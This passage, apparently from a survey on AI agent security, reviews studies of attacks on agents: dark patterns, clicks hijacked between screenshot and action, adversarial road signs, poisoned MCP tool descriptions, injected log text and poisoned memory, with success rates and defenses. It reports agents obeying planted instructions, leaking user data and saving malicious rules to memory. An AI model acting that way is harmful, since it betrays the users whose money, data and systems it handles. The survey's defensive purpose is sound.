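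More reasoning sometimes made models more susceptible to dark patterns. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's limit from 256 reasoning tokens to 16,384, the dark patterns' success rate rose from just under 40% to 71.2%. In one run with the higher limit, the model closed a pop-up for an air fryer but later cited the promotion as a clue that the product might be good. Larger versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL were also more susceptible than small ones. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. In the same simple harness, the generated dark patterns worked less often on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o (70.8% versus 78.5%). All these models are at least a year old, so the trend may not apply to current ones.

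Dark patterns can be hard to classify as planted instructions or false data. A countdown that urges the visitor to buy is close to an instruction, and an invented number of customers is false data. A pre-ticked box for premium delivery may be neither, because it gives no instruction and its label is accurate. A text filter would pass it, but the harness can catch the mistake by comparing the items and total in the basket with what the user asked for.

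Putting false statements on a web page can be enough to make an agent repeat them. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a browser, to summarize a blog post in which they had put made-up statistics and quotations. The agent repeated them without a warning.

### Between looking and clicking

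A screen agent looks at the page, spends some seconds working out what to do, and then acts, but the page can change in the meantime. Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", because what a program checked may no longer be true when the program relies on it.

Jiang and colleagues define the failure precisely. Let *s_c* be the state of the page when the agent looks and *s_u* its state when the agent acts. *Bind(a, s)* is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent has failed if

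*s_c ≠ s_u* and *Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)*,

which means that the page has changed and the same action now applies to something else. This can happen without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement loaded late and covered the spot that the agent was about to click.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents in 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. In some cases, the target moved or was covered. In others, the target stayed in place but a price or stock level changed, or a one-time password expired. Seven agents failed in every case. The other three withstood layout changes because they selected a page element rather than a position on the screen, so the click either reached the intended button or failed. They still failed whenever a value changed or a time limit ran out.

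In one case, the user allows a purchase of up to $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but the price rises to $700 while the model is reasoning, and the agent then buys. Even a perfect check for false data would have passed the page when the agent read it, because the price was correct then.

On desktops, the gap between screenshot and action is long enough for almost any change to the screen. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu then changed the screen one second after each screenshot. A new window covering the intended button intercepted Claude's click in all 45 trials. It intercepted 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's, but only because those models aimed slightly lower and Xu had positioned the window for Claude.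 An invisible layer over a web page intercepted between 91.1% and 100% of clicks for all three models. These attacks require a program already running in the user's session. An attacker with that access could do a lot of damage without the agent, so the results are better evidence of how long the gap is than of how often outsiders can exploit it.

Checking for changes just before the agent acts removes most of the time in which a page can change undetected. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that records changes to the page while the model reasons and cancels the action if it finds any. On the one framework they tested, with each case run ten times, the share of cases with a failure fell from 100% to 0%. A warning in the system prompt made no difference. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds in which a change could still go undetected. It also reacts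 to harmless changes, so a page with rotating advertisements could interrupt the agent repeatedly.

A monitor has to check the layer where the change happens. Xu compared screenshots and lists of open windows just before each click, which caught every covering window but almost none of the invisible changes inside a web page. A monitor inside the page can't detect a window that another program opens above the browser.

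Neither kind of monitor helps if the page was deceptive from the start. Jones and colleagues built a page where a harmless-looking button for entering a blog lay exactly over a hidden form on another site. Operator clicked the button and triggered a simulated payment. OpenAI has since introduced mitigations. The hidden form could have been there before the agent looked, although Jones and colleagues call this a timing failure. In that case, an instant click would have had the same result, and a monitor would have had no change to detect. The harness would need to check what the button does, as with the disguised pop-ups.

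### Cameras

Robots, drones and vehicles increasingly choose their next action using vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Anyone who can put a sign in front of the camera can therefore put words into the model's input. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model. Its software searched for the wording and colors most likely to make the model give the command the attacker wanted.

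The researchers tested three tasks on image sets, using software to add the signs to the images. A drone had to choose an empty rooftop for an emergency landing, another drone had to pick out a particular police car, and a car had to decide what to do at a crossing. For a fourth test, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car that had another vehicle in its way. The table gives the share of images for which the model produced the attacker's chosen answer, without and with a sign. For the first three tasks, the results come from images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

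| Task | Sign | GPT-4o, without → with | InternVL, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a rooftop | Added by software | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Drone finding a police car | Added by software | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Car at a crossing | Added by software | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Printed | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | Printed | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

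InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so its figures overstate the signs' effect. At the crossing, the signs added only about 18 percentage points. The robot car results are the best evidence that the attack still works with printed signs, uneven light and a real lens. But they count wrong driving commands given in response to photographs, not collisions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might respond differently.

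One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the vehicle ahead and the danger of hitting something, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so people nearby might not understand the text in the camera's view.

A text filter can't read these words, just as it can't read the words in a screenshot. Transcribing every sign would solve that problem, but the vehicle still couldn't ignore all the instructions it finds, because it has to obey some signs. The defender has to decide whose instructions count, as in the case of the employee who tells an assistant to follow a project's setup file. On a road, that means establishing who had the authority to put up the sign.

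Patterns and objects without words can also mislead a camera. Burbano and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which dirty patterns on a road misled lane detection and 3D-printed objects deceived the perception systems of autonomous vehicles. Those attacks targeted conventional vision software, so their results don't apply directly to vision-language models.

### Sensors

Sensor readings are even harder to check, because the model gets no picture to interpret. In a typical electronic thermometer, heat changes the electrical behavior of a small component. A circuit amplifies the resulting voltage, a converter turns it into a number, and software passes the number on. When "31.5" appears in the assistant's context, nothing about the number shows what produced the voltage.

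An attacker can interfere before the conversion. The crudest way is to change the conditions around the sensor. If someone holds a warm object against the thermometer in the server room, the thermometer correctly measures its own temperature, which is now higher than the room's. A subtler attack uses a signal that the sensor was not built to measure. Radio interference can create a voltage in the thermometer's wiring, and sound at the right pitch can shake the tiny moving part inside a motion sensor. Fu and Xu, in *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors* (2018), call this a transduction attack, after the transducer that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. Laser-based distance sensors have a similar weakness, and Burbano and colleagues cite an attack that added false points to the data from these sensors.

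Software after the converter can't undo this. If the thermometer signs each reading with a cryptographic key, the signature proves that the reading came from that thermometer and that nobody altered it on the way, even when the value is false. A provenance record would also correctly trace the false value to the thermometer. Defenses against planted instructions don't help either, since the reading contains none.

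Software can still reject physically impossible readings. For example, a harness could refuse to act on readings that show a room warming by 40 degrees in a second. But this catches only careless attackers, because a false value that drifts slowly, or stays at 21 degrees while the servers overheat, would pass these checks. To detect it, the assistant needs evidence that the attacker hasn't also changed, such as a reading from a second sensor of a different kind. If the readings reach the assistant through a log, anyone who can write to the log can also falsify them, without access to the thermometer.

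We can't use the success rates for pop-ups, dark patterns and signs to predict how an agent would handle false sensor readings, because those tests gave the model words or a picture in which it might have noticed something wrong. A false but plausible temperature has no such clue, so even a model that resists every planted instruction could act on it.

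## Checking tools: their descriptions and what they return

The assistant received the false temperature from a tool call, and any other tool can also return false data or a planted instruction. A tool's description is a separate entry point and needs its own checks.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. MCP lets a developer add other people's tools without writing separate code for each. A tool's maker runs a program called an MCP server, and the harness connects to it.

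The harness first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification gives the example of a weather tool, described as getting current weather information. The harness copies all this into the context, often into the system message, and later passes the model's calls to the server.

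The model has to read tool descriptions to choose a tool, so every connected tool adds its maker's text to every task, even if the model never calls that tool. For example, a weather tool's description is in the context while the model writes an email, and that description could contain an instruction about emails.

The Model Context Protocol leaves most of the protection to the harness. Its official documentation allows a server's tool list to change over time. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), servers don't have to sign their tool definitions or fix them to a version, so a server that passes an audit today may behave differently tomorrow. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification calls for harnesses to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on its behavior, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and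 the Model Context Protocol* (2026) applies the same principle to descriptions. But a harness can't tell the model to ignore every instruction in a description, because a legitimate description may need to explain how to format a date or which tool to call first.

### Dishonest tools, relayed content and altered results

People often use "tool poisoning" or "malicious tool output" for three different situations, which need different checks.

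| Situation | Example | Where the attacker's content appears | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is dishonest | The maker of a weather tool adds an instruction about emails | Description, input schema, result or the tool's own code | Vetting the maker and the code |
| An honest tool relays an attacker's content | The mailbox tool returns a stranger's email exactly as it arrived | Result | Checking the content |
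| Someone alters an honest result on the way | An intruder on the connection changes the account number in an invoice record | Result | A digital signature from the server |

A tool's result can be manipulated because the server is dishonest, because an honest tool passes on text an attacker wrote, or because someone alters the result in transit. A signature helps only against alteration in transit, since a dishonest server can sign its own false results. Vetting a mailbox tool doesn't show whether the next email it returns is safe. The model can't tell the three cases apart, because in each it may receive the same text under the same "tool" label.

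Malicious tools exist outside the lab. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* describes postmark-mcp, a package that had secretly forwarded its users' emails to attackers since September 2025. Koi Security reported it as the first documented malicious MCP server. The package forwarded the emails itself, so the attacker didn't have to mislead the model.

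Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrated the first two situations. In one experiment, the researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a server of their own. Their server offered a harmless tool until the user had approved it, then replaced the tool's description with a malicious one. The agent sent the user's chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp, although it never called the malicious tool. The user still had to confirm the outgoing message, but the stolen text was out of view at the side of the confirmation window.

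In the other experiment, the attacker had no server and sent the user a WhatsApp message. The genuine server relayed it to the agent, which leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder and suggested that models may give tool results less authority than descriptions. They reported no success rates, so the experiments show only that both attacks were possible on the agents of early 2025.

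For altered results, *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) points to another benchmark, MCPSecBench, whose 17 attacks include some on the connection between harness and server.

### Tests of tool descriptions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models obey malicious tool descriptions. They used 45 live servers with 353 real tools and wrote 1,348 test cases. Each case combined an ordinary user request with one added tool whose description contained malicious instructions. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to follow those instructions. The added tool never ran in a successful attack, so sandboxing it would not have helped.

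Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average, and in 72.8% for the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. They worked best when they changed a detail of something the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the description. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date.

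Wang and colleagues also put attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark of malicious tool results, into tool descriptions. On the open model Qwen3-8B, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases with reasoning on and 0.0% with it off. The texts written for descriptions succeeded in 41.8% and 14.0% of cases, respectively. The researchers suggest that a result stands out because it is the newest text in the context, while a description is one static entry among many. A defender who tested descriptions only with texts written for results could wrongly conclude that descriptions were safe.

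*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark, tested both positions on the same ten models. It ran 2,000 attacks on working tools, then inspected the test environment for effects such as a changed file. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Instruction in a description | Dishonest result posing as the user | Dishonest result posing as an error | Honest tool relaying an instruction | Tool asking for data it doesn't need |
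|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 30.0% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 40.0% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 40.0% | 95.0% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a dishonest result but obeyed nearly half of the malicious descriptions. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. So a model's resistance in one position is a poor predictor of its resistance in the other. Part of the difference may come from the wording, which varied between the columns. The rates for relayed instructions are all multiples of 5%, so there were probably only about 20 cases per model.

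The attack in the last column works without an instruction. The tool's input schema includes an extra field for information the tool doesn't need, and the model fills it in. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this, but the harness can catch it by checking whether the tool needs each field.

Neither benchmark includes a model from 2026. In the closest recent evidence, Saban found that malicious instructions in files loaded by a coding agent still often worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A harness loads such files as guidance, much as it loads tool descriptions, but they are a different entry point.

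Openly suspicious descriptions seem to be rare. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, analyzed 67,057 servers from six public registries. Their scanner flagged 833 as vulnerable and found suspicious descriptions on only 18. A scan can't catch changes made after it runs, so the harness can keep a copy of each approved description and disconnect the tool if the text no longer matches. This check would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp experiment, but it wouldn't catch a malicious description that the user approved by mistake.

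### Logs and telemetry

Telemetry is the set of records that software keeps of its own operation, including logs of events, measurements such as processor load, and traces that follow a request through a system. Some companies use agents to read telemetry, find the cause of a fault and sometimes repair it. An outsider can get text into these records without being on the list of who may write to them, because when a visitor sends a faulty request to the company's website, its servers often log part of it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

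In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that managed three test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site. The attacker could only use the public site, but the attacker's text ended up in the telemetry. It gave a false explanation for the site's errors and a harmful remedy, such as returning to an insecure version of a program. The agents recommended or carried out this remedy in 90% of 180 trials.

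The researchers then put ten standard prompt injection texts into the logs of the application that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of the trials. The false explanations succeeded because they resembled evidence about the fault, which makes them closer to false data than to planted instructions. The agents added true details to their diagnoses, such as the server software's version number, which could make them more convincing to a person who had to approve the repair. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so its success rate also describes older models.

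*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reports results from April 2026 for newer models. Shah put 32 attack texts into realistic cloud logs and ran each text five times on each of eight models, for 160 trials per model. The harness intercepted every command before it could run. The table shows how often six of the models issued the attacker's exact command, and how often they issued any command the harness classed as dangerous.

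| Model | Attacker's exact command | Any dangerous command, attacked logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The attacks probably affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it looks immune in the first column. It issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attacked trials and in none of the 50 harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, which is a separate problem. The classification relied on text patterns that Shah had not validated, so these two columns are approximate.

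An instruction to investigate without making repairs reduced the rate of exact commands to 30.0% for Llama and below 2% for every other model. Three guard models that checked the log contents helped much less. Each flagged at most one of the 32 texts, although they detected the same texts without the surrounding log. A guard model's score on isolated attack texts can therefore greatly overstate how well it protects this channel.

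Network engineers' agents also read tickets and chat messages, where an attacker can claim that someone has already approved a change. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models against such claims and against explicit commands. Without a defense, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. The rate fell to zero when the harness checked for approval in a separate record that the attacker couldn't edit. Each run had only one step, so the benchmark doesn't show what happens when an agent reads several results in a row.

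### Where in a run the altered result appears

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied which tool result in a run contained the attack. The agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, had 20 tasks that each called for up to three tools. Rashidi ran each task five times, each time adding a malicious instruction to the tool result at a different position.

| Position of the altered result | Attacks that succeeded | Runs that ended before the agent read it | Runs where the agent read it but did not obey |
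|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 of 20 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 of 20 | 13 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 of 20 | 19 | 1 |

The success rate falls from 60% to zero, mainly because the agent often finished before reaching the altered result. When it did read the instruction, it obeyed in 12 of 18 runs at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second, and 2 of 7 at the third. The lower rate at the third position may indicate growing resistance, but seven runs are too few to tell.

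Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first result would have stopped two-thirds of the successful attacks. This rule would be risky for a real agent, because its tasks may need many results and an attacker who knows the rule can aim for a later one. In the same tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the instruction at any position, partly because it often answered without using a tool. This overstates how well it resists instructions it has read.

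### Parsing results into typed fields

Tool results usually contain more than a task needs. The office assistant may need four facts from an invoice record, but the accounting tool also returns comments, contact details and a change history. A harness can extract those four facts, check that each has the right form, and discard the rest before the model chooses its next action.

Suppose the accounting tool returns the printing firm's invoice with a malicious instruction in the notes.

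| Field | Value returned | Rule | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 20417 | Five digits | 20417 |
| Amount | 480.00 | A number from 0.01 to 2,000.00 | 480.00 |
| Due date | 2026-12-18 | A valid date | 2026-12-18 |
| Account number | The printing firm's account | Correct length and check digits | The same number |
| Notes | An order to make a second payment | Not needed | Nothing |

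The instruction never reaches the assistant. Moving it to the amount field wouldn't help the attacker, because that field accepts only numbers between 0.01 and 2,000.00.

The parser passes a value only if the field's rule accepts it. The rule for a date or an amount accepts no sentences, so every planted instruction fails the check, however the attacker words it. The parser has an advantage over a guard model because it doesn't have to recognize attacks.

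In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) use a language model to write the rules and extract the data. Before each tool call, the model specifies the expected data, its format and its limits. After the call, the model extracts only the data that fits. They tested this with and without a separate check for free text, on 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from AgentDojo. The attack column shows how often the strongest of their three attack texts caused the malicious action.

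| Model | Tasks completed without an attack: no defense → parsing → parsing and text check | Attack success: no defense → parsing and text check |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 54.6% → 48.5% | 26.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% → 38.1% → 28.9% | 22.2% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% → 63.9% → 45.4% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

The combination stopped nearly all the attacks but made the agents much less useful. Qwen3-32B completed little more than half as many tasks as before. The three attack texts also weren't designed to get around the defense. An attacker could try to mislead the extracting model about which value to extract, because that model reads the whole untrusted result.

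When a tool's result already has labeled fields, ordinary code can extract the data more safely than a model can. MCP lets a tool declare an output schema, which the harness can use to select fields. The developer should still decide which fields to accept, because a malicious tool's schema could include a long text field to carry an injected instruction. Parsing results also doesn't protect against manipulated tool descriptions, which the model has already read by the time a result arrives.

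Most of this benefit is lost when a tool returns free text. To summarize an email, the assistant needs its body, and a rule that accepts any email also accepts any instruction, so *V* in the formula contains all strings. Yu and colleagues therefore show the text to the model separately and see whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the harness rejects the text or asks the model to remove the part that triggered the call. However, Qwen3-32B often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed information that the task needed. The check would also interfere when an employee has asked the assistant to follow a document's instructions.

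Logs suit this kind of defense because most entries have a fixed structure and an agent can usually diagnose a fault without the visitor's own words. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called AIOpsShield, which sends a marker through the public site and searches the telemetry for it to find the fields where outsiders' text can appear. When the agent reads a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one visitor caused a hundred errors. None of the earlier attacks worked with AIOpsShield in place, and the agents performed as well as before. AIOpsShield doesn't protect against a malicious tool, and its search can miss a field.

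Neither method can detect that a well-formed value is false. If a thief changes the printing firm's account number to that of another real account, the new number has the right length and valid check digits, so it also belongs to *V*. The same is true of an amount of 840.00 instead of 480.00, or a weather tool's report of 12 degrees on a freezing day. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a payment that goes to an attacker because a tool result contained the wrong email address for the payee. AgentDojo mainly tests whether an agent calls a tool it shouldn't, so an attack of this kind would barely affect the success rates in the table.

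## Checking retrieved documents and stored memory

If a false account number passes a parser, the office assistant may file the invoice in its document store or save the number in its notes. It can then use the number in a later task without opening the email. Software often uses the same method to search both documents and notes.

### How retrieval works

A company's document store holds far more text than fits in the context, so software has to choose a few passages for each request. Beforehand, it splits every document into pieces and runs each piece through an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. When a request arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and ranks the pieces by how close their vectors are to the request's. The harness then inserts the top few pieces into the context.

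The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

*cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)*,

where *q* represents the request and *d* a piece of a document. A score near 1 means that the two are about much the same thing. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested a setup with pieces of 512 characters, in which the harness inserted the eight closest to the user's message.

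The retrieval score does not reflect who wrote a piece or whether it is true. A stranger's manual can outrank the manufacturer's if its wording is closer to the request. The model also receives each piece without the rest of its document, so it may get a maintenance instruction but not the cover page that named the author.

### Retrieval and effect

An attack through a document store has to meet two conditions. The software must retrieve the attacker's text, and the text must then change the agent's answer or action:

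*P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(effect | retrieved)*.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on agents' memories and document stores. The agents retrieved the poisoned entries in 81.2% of cases, and the attack succeeded from start to finish in 62.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a success rate of about 77% when retrieval worked. The attacker could write directly to the store, which most outsiders can't do.

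Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) had set out the same two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. They added five false texts per question to a database of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. The method works less well when an agent has to act. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used it in *MemMorph* against agents that had to choose between a safe tool and a risky one. The agents retrieved a poisoned record in 80.0% of tasks on average, but chose the risky tool in only about 49%.

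A large document store used to give defenders some protection, because an attacker's document could get lost among thousands of others, but it is weak protection against text written to be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that ordinary injected text rarely comes up in response to natural questions, while text written for retrieval came up almost every time across eight embedding models. In one test, a single email caused GPT-4o to leak secret keys in more than 80% of attempts.

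Researchers have also found this kind of attack in a deployed product. According to Forkast, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in June 2025, an attack in which an email with hidden text made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organization's data. Copilot searches a user's emails and files to answer questions, so the attacker only had to get the email into the user's mailbox.

### How agents write and reload memory

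An agent's memory is whatever the harness keeps from one session for use in later ones. Some assistants keep a list of facts about the user, and the harness puts the whole list in the system message every time. In others, a second model extracts short facts from each conversation, merges them with older ones and stores them for retrieval. Coding agents often use text files in the project folder.

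Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which text gets into memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- A standing rule in the system message tells the agent to save whatever seems important, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The agent summarizes a session when the context fills up or the session ends, and the summary goes into memory. Developers call this compaction.
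- The agent turns a task it has completed into a procedure that it can reuse.

In the last three, the model selects what to keep, so an attacker doesn't have to include an instruction to save anything. Compaction also mixes material from every source in the session, and Dash and colleagues note that compaction prompts typically don't include instructions to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

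Text can gain authority when an assistant saves it to memory and reloads it later. Suppose a stranger emails the assistant to say that the printing firm has changed banks. The assistant first sees the email under the "tool" label, with the sender's address above it. It then writes a note that gives the firm's new account number but leaves out the sender. A month later, the harness loads the note into the system message, where the model treats it like the developer's own words.

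Das and colleagues point out that this gets past defenses built for tool output. A filter on tool results never checks the note, because the note doesn't come from a tool. Training a model to trust the system message above other text makes the problem worse, because the attacker's claim is now in the system message.

An agent can also move text to where it has more influence, without being told to. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted a malicious instruction in a file of project preferences, telling the agent to install an unsafe version of a software package. GPT-5.2 didn't recognize the instruction as malicious and moved it into the file that its harness loads at the start of every session.

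### How often outside text gets into memory

In some systems, any user can plant a memory that affects other users. MINJA, a query-only attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, works on agents whose users share one memory. The agent stores its exchanges with the attacker as experience and later uses them when helping someone else. Forkast reports a success rate above 80% for agents that check their memory before responding.

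An outsider who can only send an email or publish a web page has a harder task, and success depends heavily on the agent. Dash and colleagues tested such attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes, two personal agents that keep memories between sessions. They first checked whether the attacker's content had reached memory. If it had, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the content affected the agent's actions.

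| Attacker's content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: had an effect once stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: had an effect once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An order that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated so that a summary will keep it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
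| A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A task that becomes a harmful procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The averages of 34% and 67% count every attack that reached memory, whether or not it caused harm. If we multiply the two rates for each kind of attack and then average the results, we find that the attacks changed later behavior in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

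Hermes did worse for two reasons. It saves more freely, with a loose rule about what to keep and a limit of only 2,200 characters before compaction starts. It also loads its stored memory into the system message at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieved memories only when the model searched for them. Both features help an agent with long tasks, so a developer who removes them loses that benefit.

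These figures come from one open model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, chat and web tasks, the researchers pasted the attacker's content into the input, labeled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it.

A more determined attacker has much more success against OpenClaw. In *AI agent security*, published in The Next Web on July 20, 2026, Constantin (2026) reported that research teams had broken agents in four different ways in about ten days, one of them through poisoned memory. The MemGhost attack also appeared that month. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on personal agents that read email. They trained the model that MemGhost uses on an imitation of such an agent, and the attack is limited to one email per victim. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign that it had,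 and acted on it in a later session.

It met all three conditions in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the agents checked the inbox on a schedule. When a user asked for the check and got a reply, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. All five kinds of handwritten injection scored zero on both models.

The benchmark favors the attacker in one respect, because it tests only false memories that were known to work once they were stored. The researchers began with 200 and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behavior when inserted directly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the 5% for OpenClaw above unless the preparation accounts for most of the difference. The models differed too, and MemGhost's training rewarded it for reaching the files that an agent reloads every time, so a defender should protect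 those files first.

Gadgil and colleagues briefly tried to get coding agents to overwrite their own memory files with outside content and found it difficult. They gave no success rates, and MemGhost suggests that a trained attacker would have done better. Their main experiment started with the malicious text already in a file. Such text can get there without any injection, because developers often copy one another's configuration files from public repositories. Each figure in the table below comes from ten trials.

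| Model | Print the user's private key | Install an unsafe package | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models refused to expose the key but usually installed the package, which looked like a routine requirement of the project. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is misleading because the model accepted the instruction but left the user to carry it out. The researchers put each goal in a different file, so we can't tell how much of the difference between columns is due to the file rather than the goal.

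An agent can refuse an injected instruction without removing it. In three-session sequences, Opus 4.7 recognized the credit card rule as a probable injection and never followed it, but it usually asked the user for permission to delete the rule rather than deleting it outright. The rule remained at the end of 9 in 10 sequences, and a weaker model that opens the same project later may obey it.

### Orders and statements

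A stored memory can do harm even if it contains no instruction. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this with an attack called GhostWriter. They gave AI office assistants a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar invites, then sent each assistant one message from an attacker and, later, an ordinary request from a user. In one scenario, the attacker's email says that a colleague has a new address. When the user asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

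The researchers wrote 16 scenarios and ran each one five times on every combination of five memory systems and four models. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The assistants stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time, mainly because these memory systems save nearly everything they receive. The content then changed the assistant's behavior in about 60% of cases.

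The same assistants mostly resisted an ordinary injection. Torres and colleagues tested an attack text from AgentDojo, which failed almost every time on three of the five memory systems. On a fourth, MemoryOS, it succeeded in 1% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The assistants stored this text about as often as they stored GhostWriter's, but they seldom retrieved it because its wording had little to do with later requests, so it rarely affected them.

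The fifth system, ExpeL, showed the opposite pattern. It obeyed the ordinary injection 92% of the time, the highest rate of the five, yet it was the least vulnerable to GhostWriter, at 28% to 63%. ExpeL stores records of past tasks and treats them as examples to learn from, so a false fact in one of them carries less weight. Testing only with ordinary injections would not have revealed this relative resistance to GhostWriter.

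Each scenario came in two versions. The directive version gives an order, such as a rule to copy an outside address on every email to a client, while the descriptive version presents the same content as a fact or a polite request. Torres and colleagues tested two injection detectors on both versions. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the directive versions and 6% of the descriptive ones.

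The detector seems to have reacted largely to tone. Some of the descriptive messages were planted instructions phrased as polite requests, and the softer wording was enough to hide them. Even a better detector wouldn't reliably catch the false facts, because an honest sender could have written the same words, as with the wrong account number on the invoice.

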